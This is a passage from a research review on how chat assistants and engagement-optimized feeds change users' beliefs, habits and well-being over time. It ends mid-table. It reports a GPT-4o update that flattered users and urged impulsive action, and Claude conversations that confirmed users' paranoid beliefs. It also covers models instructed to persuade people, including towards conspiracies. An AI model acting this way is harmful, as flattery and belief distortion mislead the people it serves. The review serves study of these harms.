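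Over time, people with the memory assistant disclosed more and more about themselves compared with the others, though they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. The change appeared only when the researchers counted disclosures in the transcripts, so a survey would have missed it.

After five days, people rated sharing intimate information with a chatbot 0.74 points more acceptable than before, and seeking friendship from one 0.47 points more acceptable. People whose chatbot had no personalization, and those whose chatbot had memory, became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, but those whose chatbot had a profile of them did not. Akbulut and colleagues wonder whether an assistant that repeats profile details back to its user seems too machine-like to replace a friend.

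Everyone in the trial used an AI, so some of the rise with repetition may come from answering the same questions every day. But participants did become more comfortable with AI advice, which fits the shift that Shi and colleagues found over 28 days of ChatGPT use.

Following an assistant's advice isn't necessarily a mistake. Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Luettgau and others in which people reported acting on advice about health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation, but their well-being did not improve. They also cite experiments by Landes and others in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the reasons given for it were poor.

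### How long a changed belief lasts

Studies of persuasion have followed people for longer than studies of flattery have. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people discussed a British policy question for about 14 minutes with a human persuader or with an AI that the researchers had instructed to change their minds. Among the 2,782 people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, the AI raised people's donations to a charity, but about four and a half months later it no longer affected what they gave.

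*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after one month. The two results suggest that most of the change fades within months and a small part persists. The conversations were designed to persuade, though, and most people who ask an assistant about politics haven't chosen one instructed to change their views.

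Language models' ability to persuade can correct false beliefs or spread them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), one conversation lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 12.1 points out of 100 when the model argued against it, and raised belief by 13.6 points when the model argued for it. The researchers measured both effects right after the conversation. In one case, a corrective message then brought the person's belief below where it had started. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative conversations, also measured beliefs only right after the conversation, and acknowledges that the shifts may be temporary.

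Some beneficial effects have lasted at least a few weeks. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an AI led people through reflection on their own thinking. Their intellectual humility rose by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with a control group, and the whole gain remained 14 days later. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared AI conversations about a common misconception with textbook reading and with a neutral AI chat. Ten days later, people who had discussed the misconception believed it least. By two months, the gap between them and the textbook readers had narrowed, and the neutral group still believed it most. An assistant that disagrees with its user can evidently do lasting good, but ratings of single replies tend to discourage disagreement.

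### Opinions picked up while writing

People can also absorb a model's views without discussing them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant configured to favour one side, which affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes also moved towards the position of a biased autocomplete. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift, and the suggestions influenced people more than ready-made arguments did.

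*Reactive Writers* (2026) analysed 1,291 writing sessions and interviewed 19 writers to find out how this happens. People often began weighing the assistant's suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas, and then elaborated on those suggestions. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text. A company that scored such a tool by how many suggestions people accept would miss the change in their opinions. But the researchers in the two sets of opinion experiments built the bias in, so the results don't show that such scoring would produce it. The researchers also measured attitudes only at the end of the task.

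### Lasting effects and growing effects

An effect can last without growing, or grow and then disappear when a person stops using the product. To see whether an effect grows, researchers have to ask the same question after several sessions and check whether the gap between randomly assigned groups widens. They have to ask again after the sessions end to see whether the effect lasts.

| Study | Exposure | Last measurement | What the design can detect |
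|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | One reply or one conversation | Immediately afterwards | An immediate effect only |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, longest trial | 12 conversations in three weeks | End of the trial | Growth caused by flattery, compared with a neutral assistant |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five conversations in five days | End of the trial | Growth caused by personalization; change with use, but not its cause |
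| Hackenburg and colleagues | Usually one conversation per issue | Five to ten months later | How much of a single conversation's effect lasts |
| Co-writing experiments | One writing task | Immediately afterwards | An immediate effect only |

Bias can also grow within a single task. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people to judge whether arrays of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy. After 150 judgements alone, participants made 300 more in which they answered, saw a biased AI's answer and could then revise their own. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed. The judgements they made before seeing the AI's answer also became more biased, which is a change in the person. But these were hundreds of quick judgements about faces, and the result may not apply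 to opinions that people hold dear.

Nobody has combined repeated conversations on one subject with a follow-up months later, which would show whether changes of belief accumulate. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future work. The question matters because part of the effect they measured lasted. If 60% of the remaining effect faded every month, about a ten-thousandth would be left after ten months, but they found about 15%, so the fading must slow down. If each conversation left behind 1.9 points that never faded, ten conversations would leave 19 points, more than the immediate effect of any one of them. The total could be smaller because later conversations might repeat arguments the person had already heard, and a friend, a newspaper or another assistant might argue the opposite in between.

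## Logs, panels and incidents from deployed systems

Logs from deployed systems cover millions of people over years of ordinary use, including people who would never sign up for an experiment. Without random assignment, though, researchers can't tell from logs alone whether a feed changed a person's tastes or only adapted to tastes they already had.

### What feeds recommend and what people watch

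In an *audit*, researchers set up accounts with invented habits and record what a service recommends to them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes an audit of X in which AI agents ran the accounts. The algorithmic feed showed accounts posing as left-leaning users 80% more toxic content than the chronological feed did, but the researchers detected no difference for right-leaning accounts. The algorithmic feed also showed 22% more right-leaning content to left-leaning accounts and 25% more to right-leaning ones, and it showed right-leaning accounts 17% less left-leaning content.

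Earlier audits of Twitter had mixed results. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) describes one by Bandy and Diakopoulos, in which the algorithm showed accounts a wider variety of sources than they would otherwise have seen, but suppressed bipartisan accounts and amplified niche partisan ones. Whether that feed was narrower depends on what the researcher measures. Twitter probably also changed its algorithm between audits, which makes their results hard to compare.

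Audits that use automated accounts can test part of the harm claim by showing which content the ranking selects, but they can't show whether that content changes users, because an automated account has no tastes to change. A real person might also scroll past everything the audit counted.

Audits find that recommenders promote extreme content, but viewing records show that real users rarely watch it unless it fits their existing preferences. Some researchers call this mismatch the *amplification paradox*. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) reviews earlier work that found most viewers of extreme videos on YouTube got there through links on other sites or by going straight to the video. Most of those viewers already felt strong gender or racial resentment.

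*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news platform's records, cautions that logged recommendations don't include everything a reader saw and that clicks don't fully measure attention. A reader whose log contains many publishers and subjects may still be getting political coverage from only one side.

### Separating the user's choices from YouTube's

Viewing records leave out the recommendations a person ignored, and audits leave out what the person would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) combined the two methods in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They chose 125 people's viewing histories, each 120 videos long, from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans. Of these, 32 came from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from people who watched varying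 amounts of far-right news. The researchers oversampled the far-right histories because these made up about 1% of the total.

For each history, four automated accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always watched the top video in the sidebar, one watched a random sidebar video, and one watched a random homepage video.

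The accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the account that copied the person's viewing. The difference was small for centrists and largest for people who watched the most far-right content. The recommended videos also didn't become more extreme over the 60 steps. After watching several far-right videos in quick succession, people went on to watch more partisan videos than the recommendations would have given them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that such a burst reflects a change in what the person wants, not a sudden change in what YouTube offers.

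In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history began watching the videos a centrist person had watched. After the accounts had watched 30 to 40 of these, far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar. A few remained on the homepage after 90, and they faded more slowly when the account had a longer far-right history. A user who loses interest in far-right videos can therefore steer the sidebar away from them fairly quickly.

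These results are good evidence that YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 did not push people towards more partisan videos than they would have picked for themselves. They are weaker evidence about what a system optimized for engagement recommends without intervention, because YouTube may have overridden its engagement objective where that objective did the most harm. It changed its algorithm in 2019 and claimed that the changes cut the watch time of "borderline" videos by 50% to 70%. The evidence is also limited because the accounts watched months' worth of videos in two or three days, and the histories came only from desktop computers.

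Hosseinmardi and colleagues use *preference* for the difference between what a person watched and what the recommendations would have given them. A further limitation, which matters more for slow change, is that the feed may have partly created that preference. Suppose a man came to like heated arguments through three years of using a feed, and now searches for them himself. An account that copied his history and then followed the recommendations would watch milder videos than he does, and the comparison would count the whole difference as his preference. The method measures how much the algorithm contributes to the next 60 videos, given the person's state at the start, but can't show how the person got into that state.

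*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* instead studies people whose views became more extreme. Because it selects people by how they ended up, it can show what they watched along the way, but not how many others watched the same videos and didn't change.

### Emotional conversations in ChatGPT's logs

Companies that run chat assistants can study their logs by using a language model to classify conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, did this for more than 3 million conversations. The classifiers labeled signs such as loneliness, dependence and affectionate language, and the researchers kept only the labels.

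The analysis focused on *power users*, meaning anyone who on some day was among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. About 6,000 of them spoke mostly English. For most classifiers, most of this group had fewer than 1% of their conversations flagged, if any. Emotional use was concentrated in the top tenth, a few of whom triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations. The month-long ChatGPT trial included few people like these, and its average participant barely exceeded the required five minutes a day.

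The researchers also followed the power users for about three months and fitted a trend line to each person's share of emotional conversations. The trend was flat or downward for most users and upward for a small group.

Some of the downward slopes may come from how the study selected people. Anyone who enters a study on an exceptionally heavy day will probably use the product less afterwards, and if heavy days are also emotional ones, the emotional share will fall too. The trend analysis also covers only people with at least 14 days of use, so it leaves out anyone who stopped early. Phang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the assistant or something in the person's life caused the upward slopes. A few people's slopes could rise because ChatGPT made them dependent or because they were going through a divorce.

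### Distorted beliefs in Claude's logs

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for more specific harms in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so they mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. A language model rated each conversation on a scale from "none" to "severe".

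Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In one typical pattern, a user suspected that relatives or intelligence services were watching them, and over dozens of messages the assistant treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that roughly 6% of a sample of 1 million conversations sought such guidance.

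In some transcripts, the harm seemed to have already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of them still expressed the belief and no regret, much like Bob after his conversion in Carroll and colleagues' example. In another 0.018%, users had taken actions that didn't fit their values, typically sending a message that Claude had drafted, and then regretted it.

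The true rates could be higher or lower. Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound, because people who regret following the assistant's advice may never come back to say so. But rare events are also easy to overcount. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would add 0.05 percentage points, about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which isn't precise enough to rule out an error rate that small.

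The researchers also couldn't measure how distortions accumulate across conversations, because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. They argue that small distortions compound, since someone who acts on a false belief ends up in a situation shaped by it. Within single conversations, they found that the potential to distort beliefs usually escalated as the user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on it. The potential to distort value judgements or actions mostly stayed level.

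Both log studies come from Anthropic, which sells the assistant. The company acknowledges that analyses published by AI companies often address the companies' own questions, and in spring 2026 it let three outside institutions design and run studies on Claude's usage data.

### The same people a year later

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it most intensively at first tended to remain heavy users, and came to use it more for companionship and to tell it more about themselves. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. These figures exclude the 108 who had quit.

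After adjusting for well-being at the start, the researchers found no significant direct association between use at the start and well-being a year later. They did find an indirect association, because heavier users at the start tended to be heavier users at the end, and heavier users at the end had lower well-being. Multiplying these two associations gives −0.03 standard deviations for intensity of use, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The researchers attribute most of the gap in well-being at the end to displacement, because heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time this way had lower well-being.

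We would see the same pattern if the causes ran the other way. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being together in the final survey. A woman who moved to a new city between the surveys might be seeing fewer people, feeling worse and chatting more just because of the move. Adjusting for how she felt before the move doesn't correct for this.

Attrition makes the results harder still to interpret, since 63% of the original participants didn't return. Nearly all of them had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them, but people who had used the chatbot service more intensively were less likely to return, and so were people with higher well-being. The researchers therefore used a *Heckman correction*, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adjusts the results for it. The correction works best with a variable that predicts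 returning but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. The researchers used the number of tasks a person had previously completed on Prolific, which may not meet that condition, because people who spend their evenings on paid surveys may also see fewer friends. Zhang and colleagues accept that the correction can't remove bias from causes they didn't observe.

For *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), Suh, Hadley and Saha surveyed 114 of the 149 people who had completed a five-week experiment the year before. The survey, run in August 2025, measured *problematic use*, meaning use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with the rest of their life. People whose motivation to use AI had been one standard deviation stronger at the end of the experiment scored 0.37 points higher on a five-point scale of problematic use a year later. The motives included escape, company,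 entertainment and practical help, and they found no clear evidence that any one of these mattered more than the others.

Using AI to manage feelings and overcome difficulties accounted for most of the association, and how often people used it accounted for much less. But the researchers measured this emotional use at the same time as problematic use, and the two measures overlap. The scale they adapted counts turning to the assistant to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a sign of problematic use, so someone who uses AI to manage their feelings will score higher almost by definition.

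Nobody measured problematic use at the start, so some people may have had strong motives in 2024 because they were already struggling to control their use. Problematic use was also rare, with only seven people scoring above the middle of the scale. The people who dropped out may have been the most likely to develop it. They were younger and more impulsive than those who stayed, and more of them had reported a mental-health condition (74% versus 47%).

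The original experiment allows one randomized comparison. In 2024, some participants were assigned to use an assistant for at least 10 minutes a day on social and emotional subjects, while others carried on as normal. A year later, Suh and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in problematic use, loneliness or motivation. With 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.54 standard deviations or more. Five weeks of assigned use evidently had no large lasting effect on the people who remained in the study, but it could have had a small one.

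### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation. In spring 2025, OpenAI gave such ratings a larger role in training an update to GPT-4o, and later published two accounts of what went wrong.

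According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, including whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

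A made-up example shows how two changes that are harmless separately can do this together. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.60 on the main signal and 0.40 on the ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.50 and 0.70. Adding the ratings at a fifth of the total weight leaves the honest reply ahead, 0.56 to 0.54. If some other change instead raises the flattering reply's main-signal score to 0.53, the honest reply is still ahead, 0.60 to 0.53. Both changes together put the flattering reply ahead, 0.564 to 0.56, which an engineer who tested each one separately would have missed.

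Before the launch, the model did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which run it on fixed sets of questions, and small A/B tests suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they weren't specifically checking for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it among those it used to decide on a launch. Its published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the users' approval and shipped the update.

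OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The company then promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and consider letting volunteers try new models before release.

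This incident is the most direct evidence from a deployed assistant for the first link, that the objective selects the behaviour. It also shows an outer loop in operation. The A/B tests counted thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between paired replies, and patterns of use, so they measured much the same short-term approval as the new training signal and were unlikely to catch a fault it had caused. But OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings. It says only that they "likely" amplified the shift.

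The incident is much weaker evidence for the other links. Most users had the sycophantic model for about four days, and OpenAI did not report whether their beliefs or habits changed, or whether any changes accumulated. The users who complained objected to the model's replies, not to changes in themselves. They could also object because the model had changed suddenly, and a model that became slightly more flattering every month might never have provoked such complaints.

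In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. It said it would add stricter checks and also revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", a revision that would change the training objective.

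## Optimizing for long-term outcomes

Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI promised to do, extends the objective to include the later effects of a reply or recommendation. This restores the term V that a myopic objective drops. This is hard because the outcome arrives months after the choices that helped cause it. If one kind of video raised people's satisfaction six months later by 0.01 standard deviations, a company would need about 157,000 people per group to detect the effect, by the formula given earlier, and a feed has thousands of kinds of video to compare.

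### Predicting a slow outcome from a fast one

Companies therefore look for early signs of the outcome they want. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. The standard problem is to use a week of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change in ranking will affect the number of daily users six months later.

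A *surrogate* is an early measurement that stands in for a late outcome. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) points out that medicine has long used surrogates because a trial that waited for every patient's final outcome could take too long. A *surrogate index* combines several early measurements into one prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra day a person uses an app in one week is associated with a 4-percentage-point higher chance of still using it six months later. If a new feed raises average use from 3.0 to 3.1 days a week, the index predicts a 0.4-point increase in that chance.

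The prediction is right only if the feed affects the long-term outcome entirely through the measurements in the index. One workshop participant described how a team can accidentally break this condition. The team finds that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it sends everybody a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, and the index rises with it, but nobody is more likely to stay. The condition also fails for any permanent change to a feed, because the feed keeps affecting people after the early measurements end.

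Old usage records can also mislead, because someone with a lot of free time who uses an app heavily this week will probably do so next year, whatever the feed recommends. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that companies should learn surrogates from past experiments where they can, but few companies have run enough long experiments. *Impatient Bandits* treats early outcomes as imperfect evidence of the long-term outcome, which is safer than treating them as full substitutes for it.

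Simple surrogates work fairly well for ordinary business decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) tested them on 200 Netflix experiments, using early values of an outcome to predict its later values. Based on two-month results, Netflix would also have launched 79% of the changes that the index favoured, and the index found 65% of all the changes that Netflix would have launched. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Netflix analysis in which decisions at two weeks and at two months agreed 95% of the time. These figures are compatible if few changes are worth launching. If 20 of 200 are, an index with this accuracy would miss seven and wrongly approve three or four, and still be right about 95% of the time.

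### When the short run and the long run disagree

Most workshop participants thought effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run. If so, optimizing for the long run would change few of a platform's decisions. But participants named signals of content quality as one of the exceptions, and those signals are closely related to the harms discussed here.

Facebook randomly assigned some users to a feed whose ranking used fewer terms for quality. Removing the terms that demoted clickbait and ad-heavy pages had the largest effect. After one month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years they were less active than other users. In another experiment, Facebook sent people only the notifications it considered relevant. Time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group a year later. YouTube lowered the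 ranking of videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, which cut watch time by 0.5% after three weeks. Within three months, watch time had passed that of the comparison group.

These cases match the invented clickbait example, in which a loss of trust takes time to reduce use. In each case, a two-week test would have favoured the worse feed. The number of other such cases is uncertain because companies run few long experiments and usually end tests with bad early results. Sigerson and colleagues note that ending those tests leaves more evidence about changes that looked good than about changes that looked bad. The Netflix comparison also lasted only two months, while Pandora's listeners took more than a year to adjust to ads.

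### YouTube's change of measure

YouTube's best-known step away from ranking by clicks came in March 2012. Its *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compares ranking by clicks to recommending a television programme because many people landed on it while changing channels. According to Businessworld, Cristos Goodrow of YouTube recalls that views fell at first, but watch time then had its second-largest rise ever and most videos with misleading thumbnails and titles started to disappear. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that retention also rose in the long term.

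YouTube's switch to watch time changed what its score measured but barely lengthened the optimization horizon, since YouTube knows within minutes how long somebody watched a video. The switch also served the company, which wanted more viewing. YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* compares the site's 4 billion hours a month with the several hours a day the average household spends watching television, and concludes that YouTube has a lot of growing to do.

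YouTube later took longer-term effects into account. In an experiment that diversified the recommendations on its home page, more people watched something each day than in the control group, and the gap was still growing after four months.

### Rewarding return visits

Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images, has described in detail how it turned retention into a training signal. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) starts with people who had used the service on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them became regular users, active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The team trained a model on hundreds of thousands of examples to find what those people had done differently on the day between the two periods. Given one person who became a regular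 user and one who didn't, the model correctly identified the regular user 65% to 70% of the time.

Saving images and exploring from one image to related ones predicted regular use. Browsing many subjects lightly predicted less regular use once the researchers adjusted for how much each person had seen, though it had predicted more before the adjustment. They therefore added terms to the ranking score, including one that rewards an item for the saves and downloads that come later in the session. In an online test, this reward raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly users by 0.1%.

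Another term penalizes images that people open and abandon within a second. The first version improved the overall figures, but longer measurement showed falling retention among less regular users. Those users decide faster, so the team lowered their threshold to half a second. In a month-long test of the new version, time spent rose by 0.35% and people hid or reported fewer items.

The results elsewhere are of similar size. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test at Pinterest of a model trained to predict whether people come back to an item. Each group had about 12 million people, and the model raised the number of active users by about 0.1%. *SWIM* (2026) describes a new ranking method at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company whose users already spend over two hours a day on its main feed. The method raised time spent by 0.351%, or at least 25 seconds a day, and a seven-day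 measure of retention by 0.048%.

### An algorithm that looks past the session

These methods add hand-picked early signs to a score. Reinforcement learning can instead learn for itself how a recommendation affects later rewards, but the data it needs grow with the length of the plan, so designers usually stop at the end of the session. Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, explain what this leaves out with a shop's monthly sales:

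sales per month = sales per recommendation × recommendations per session × sessions per month

A myopic system raises sales per recommendation even if the other factors in total sales fall. A system that plans one session at a time doesn't account for the number of sessions, so it might show only items that people need today and none that would give them a reason to return. Mazoure and colleagues propose *Short Horizon Policy Improvement*, which plans over a short period and adds a bonus at the end for the value the user is likely to bring afterwards. One version learns from stored records.

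1. Collect logs from the present recommender. Each entry holds the user's state, the item shown, the reward and the state that followed.
2. Learn a function V(x) that estimates the total reward a user in state x will go on to yield under the present recommender. Training brings V(x) as close as possible to r + γV(x′), where r is the reward, x′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor.
3. For each logged recommendation, calculate its advantage over k steps, where k is about the length of a session:

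   advantage = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r₍k−1₎ + γᵏV(state after k steps) − V(state at the start)

The term γᵏV(state after k steps) is the bonus.
4. Because the old recommender chose the logged items, weight the later rewards and the bonus by how much more or less likely the new recommender is to make the same choices. Keep the weights between 0.5 and 2 so that a few entries don't dominate.
5. Train a model to predict the advantage from the user's state and the item. The new recommender shows the item with the highest predicted advantage. Repeat from step 3 with the new recommender.

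Without the bonus, this is ordinary planning within a session. If k is also 1, it is a myopic system.

To see what the bonus does in the ten-session examples, suppose that each session holds one item (k = 1), that γ = 1, and that the old recommender chose at random between solid items and clickbait. In its logs, users who have just lost their trust yield an average of 13.5 over the remaining nine sessions, while users who still have it yield 19.5. In the first session, clickbait therefore scores 5 + 13.5 = 18.5 and a solid item scores 4 + 19.5 = 23.5, so the new system shows the solid item.

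The bonus that stops the system from showing clickbait also leads it to build a habit when the habit-forming item that starts at 3 replaces the clickbait. After one showing of that item, users yield an average total of 45 over the next nine sessions, compared with 40.5 for users who have not seen it. The habit-forming item scores 3 + 45 = 48 and the solid item 4 + 40.5 = 44.5, so the system shows the habit-forming item.

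Mazoure and colleagues tested the method in simulation. One simulator modeled 10,000 users and was fitted to three weeks of records from a real service, with the likelihood that a person would renew a subscription as the long-term reward. The new method scored −0.29, compared with −0.69 for the recommender that had produced the data, −1.02 for a session-length planner and −1.53 for a myopic system. Because the method assumes that people's preferences stay the same, it can detect that a recommendation makes someone come back more often but can't model changes in their tastes. The researchers left trials on real services and on users whose tastes change to future work.

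*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a learning system that Kuaishou deployed to maximize the lifelong value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. On live streams, where the company used it to optimize revenue, it raised revenue by 38.64%. On the short-video feed, it raised watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. These are long-term gains for the company, but revenue doesn't measure whether viewers were glad they spent more.

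### Asking people, and judging the items

Surveys are the most direct alternative to measuring use. Five of the seven platforms at a workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues already used surveys about single items, asking, for example, whether a post was worth the person's time. Several platforms, including YouTube, train models to predict the missing answers. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. Search Engine Journal quotes a YouTube representative who says the company wants to know how viewers feel as well as what they do.

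Even weak predictions of survey answers can improve a feed. When Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher long-term retention, though others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this link. Answers also depend on how the question is worded, and people respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry.

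An item survey asks about one post soon after the person saw it, so it still measures a short episode. Surveys about a person's whole experience come closer to measuring a long-term outcome, but ranking changes seldom affect the results. Effects on well-being or polarization are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months, and a Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between people who got a new ranking and people who were kept off it for six months. Survey answers that hardly change when a company changes the entire feed are of little use for training a model to choose the next video. One platform advised targeting something narrow, such as how often strangers send teenagers unwanted messages, because it had found that much easier to change than general well-being.

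Research platforms can ask users broader questions, even when they don't need the answers for training. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a news service that sends its readers a short weekly survey. The topics rotate over five weeks and include whether the service helps readers develop their interests. The service's developers found almost no published research on how long a change in recommendations takes to affect readers, or how long the effect lasts.

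### Long-term training for assistants

The same approach could apply to a chat assistant. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that developers may face a similar problem when predicting the long-run effect of changing a model or its standing instructions. However, the month-long trials are a reason to be cautious about using return visits as the outcome. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people wanted AI companionship most when they used moderately warm assistants, but those assistants did not improve their well-being.

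OpenAI's statement on sycophancy did not define long-term satisfaction. One way to measure it is to ask people to rate advice after they have acted on it and seen the results. A woman might give five stars to a reply that takes her side in a dispute with her sister, then two stars a month later, when the sisters are no longer speaking. A reward model trained on the later rating would learn to prefer a different reply. The experiment by Luettgau and others, in which people acted on an assistant's advice and felt no better afterwards, measured this kind of outcome, but for evaluation rather than training.

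Delayed ratings also have problems. The people who most regret a piece of advice may not come back to rate it, as Sharma and colleagues suspected of Claude's users. Other conversations and events during the month also affect how somebody feels about a sister, so it is hard to tell what one piece of advice did. Simulated users could show the consequences immediately, but only as accurately as the simulation predicts them. The assistant may also have changed the user by the time they give the rating. Alice is content with her burgers by then, so a delayed rating would reward her assistant for soothing her more reliably than an immediate one would.

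### Retention and the compulsive user

The main objection to optimizing for retention is that compulsive use also raises it. Wang and colleagues justify their rewards by arguing that deeper engagement leads to longer sessions, longer sessions to faster return, and faster return to retention. They found that people came back about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones, though they acknowledge that this is a correlation. Someone who has found a good recipe site and someone who can't stop scrolling would both show this pattern. If the 31% estimate from the *Digital Addiction* experiment is roughly right, a retention score includes a lot of use that people had planned to avoid and treats it as success.

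A system optimized over a longer horizon also gets credit for any habit it builds or taste it changes. Designers can seek such changes deliberately. For example, Pinterest's reward for new interests doubles the training weight of items that a person engages with and that differ from all their established interests. In a test, it raised the share of weekly users with two or more uses for the service by 0.18%. Many of those users may be pleased, but the reward would be just as high for an interest they later regretted.

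Defenders of long-term objectives can reply that the problem is the outcome being optimized, not the length of the horizon. YouTube's move to watch time supports this, because it reduced clickbait by changing the measure while the horizon stayed short. So do the Facebook and YouTube quality signals, which engineers put into an ordinary ranking score, using the long experiment only to check that the signals were worth having. Likewise, a ten-session system that counted the sleep lost to the habit-forming item could choose solid items, and a longer horizon would then help it because the lost sleep would add up.

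This reply is right about retention, but it assumes someone can measure an outcome that the system can't distort. A system trained on satisfaction over a year can also raise its score by making people easier to satisfy, so Carroll and colleagues argue that an objective must specify whose judgement counts. A long horizon is much safer with a good outcome measure, because it gives the system more time to exploit the errors in a poor one.

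### The two remedies compared

The penalty on preference shifts keeps engagement as the main score but gives less credit for items the person would have rejected under their earlier or natural preferences.

| | Optimizing a long-term outcome | Penalizing preference shifts |
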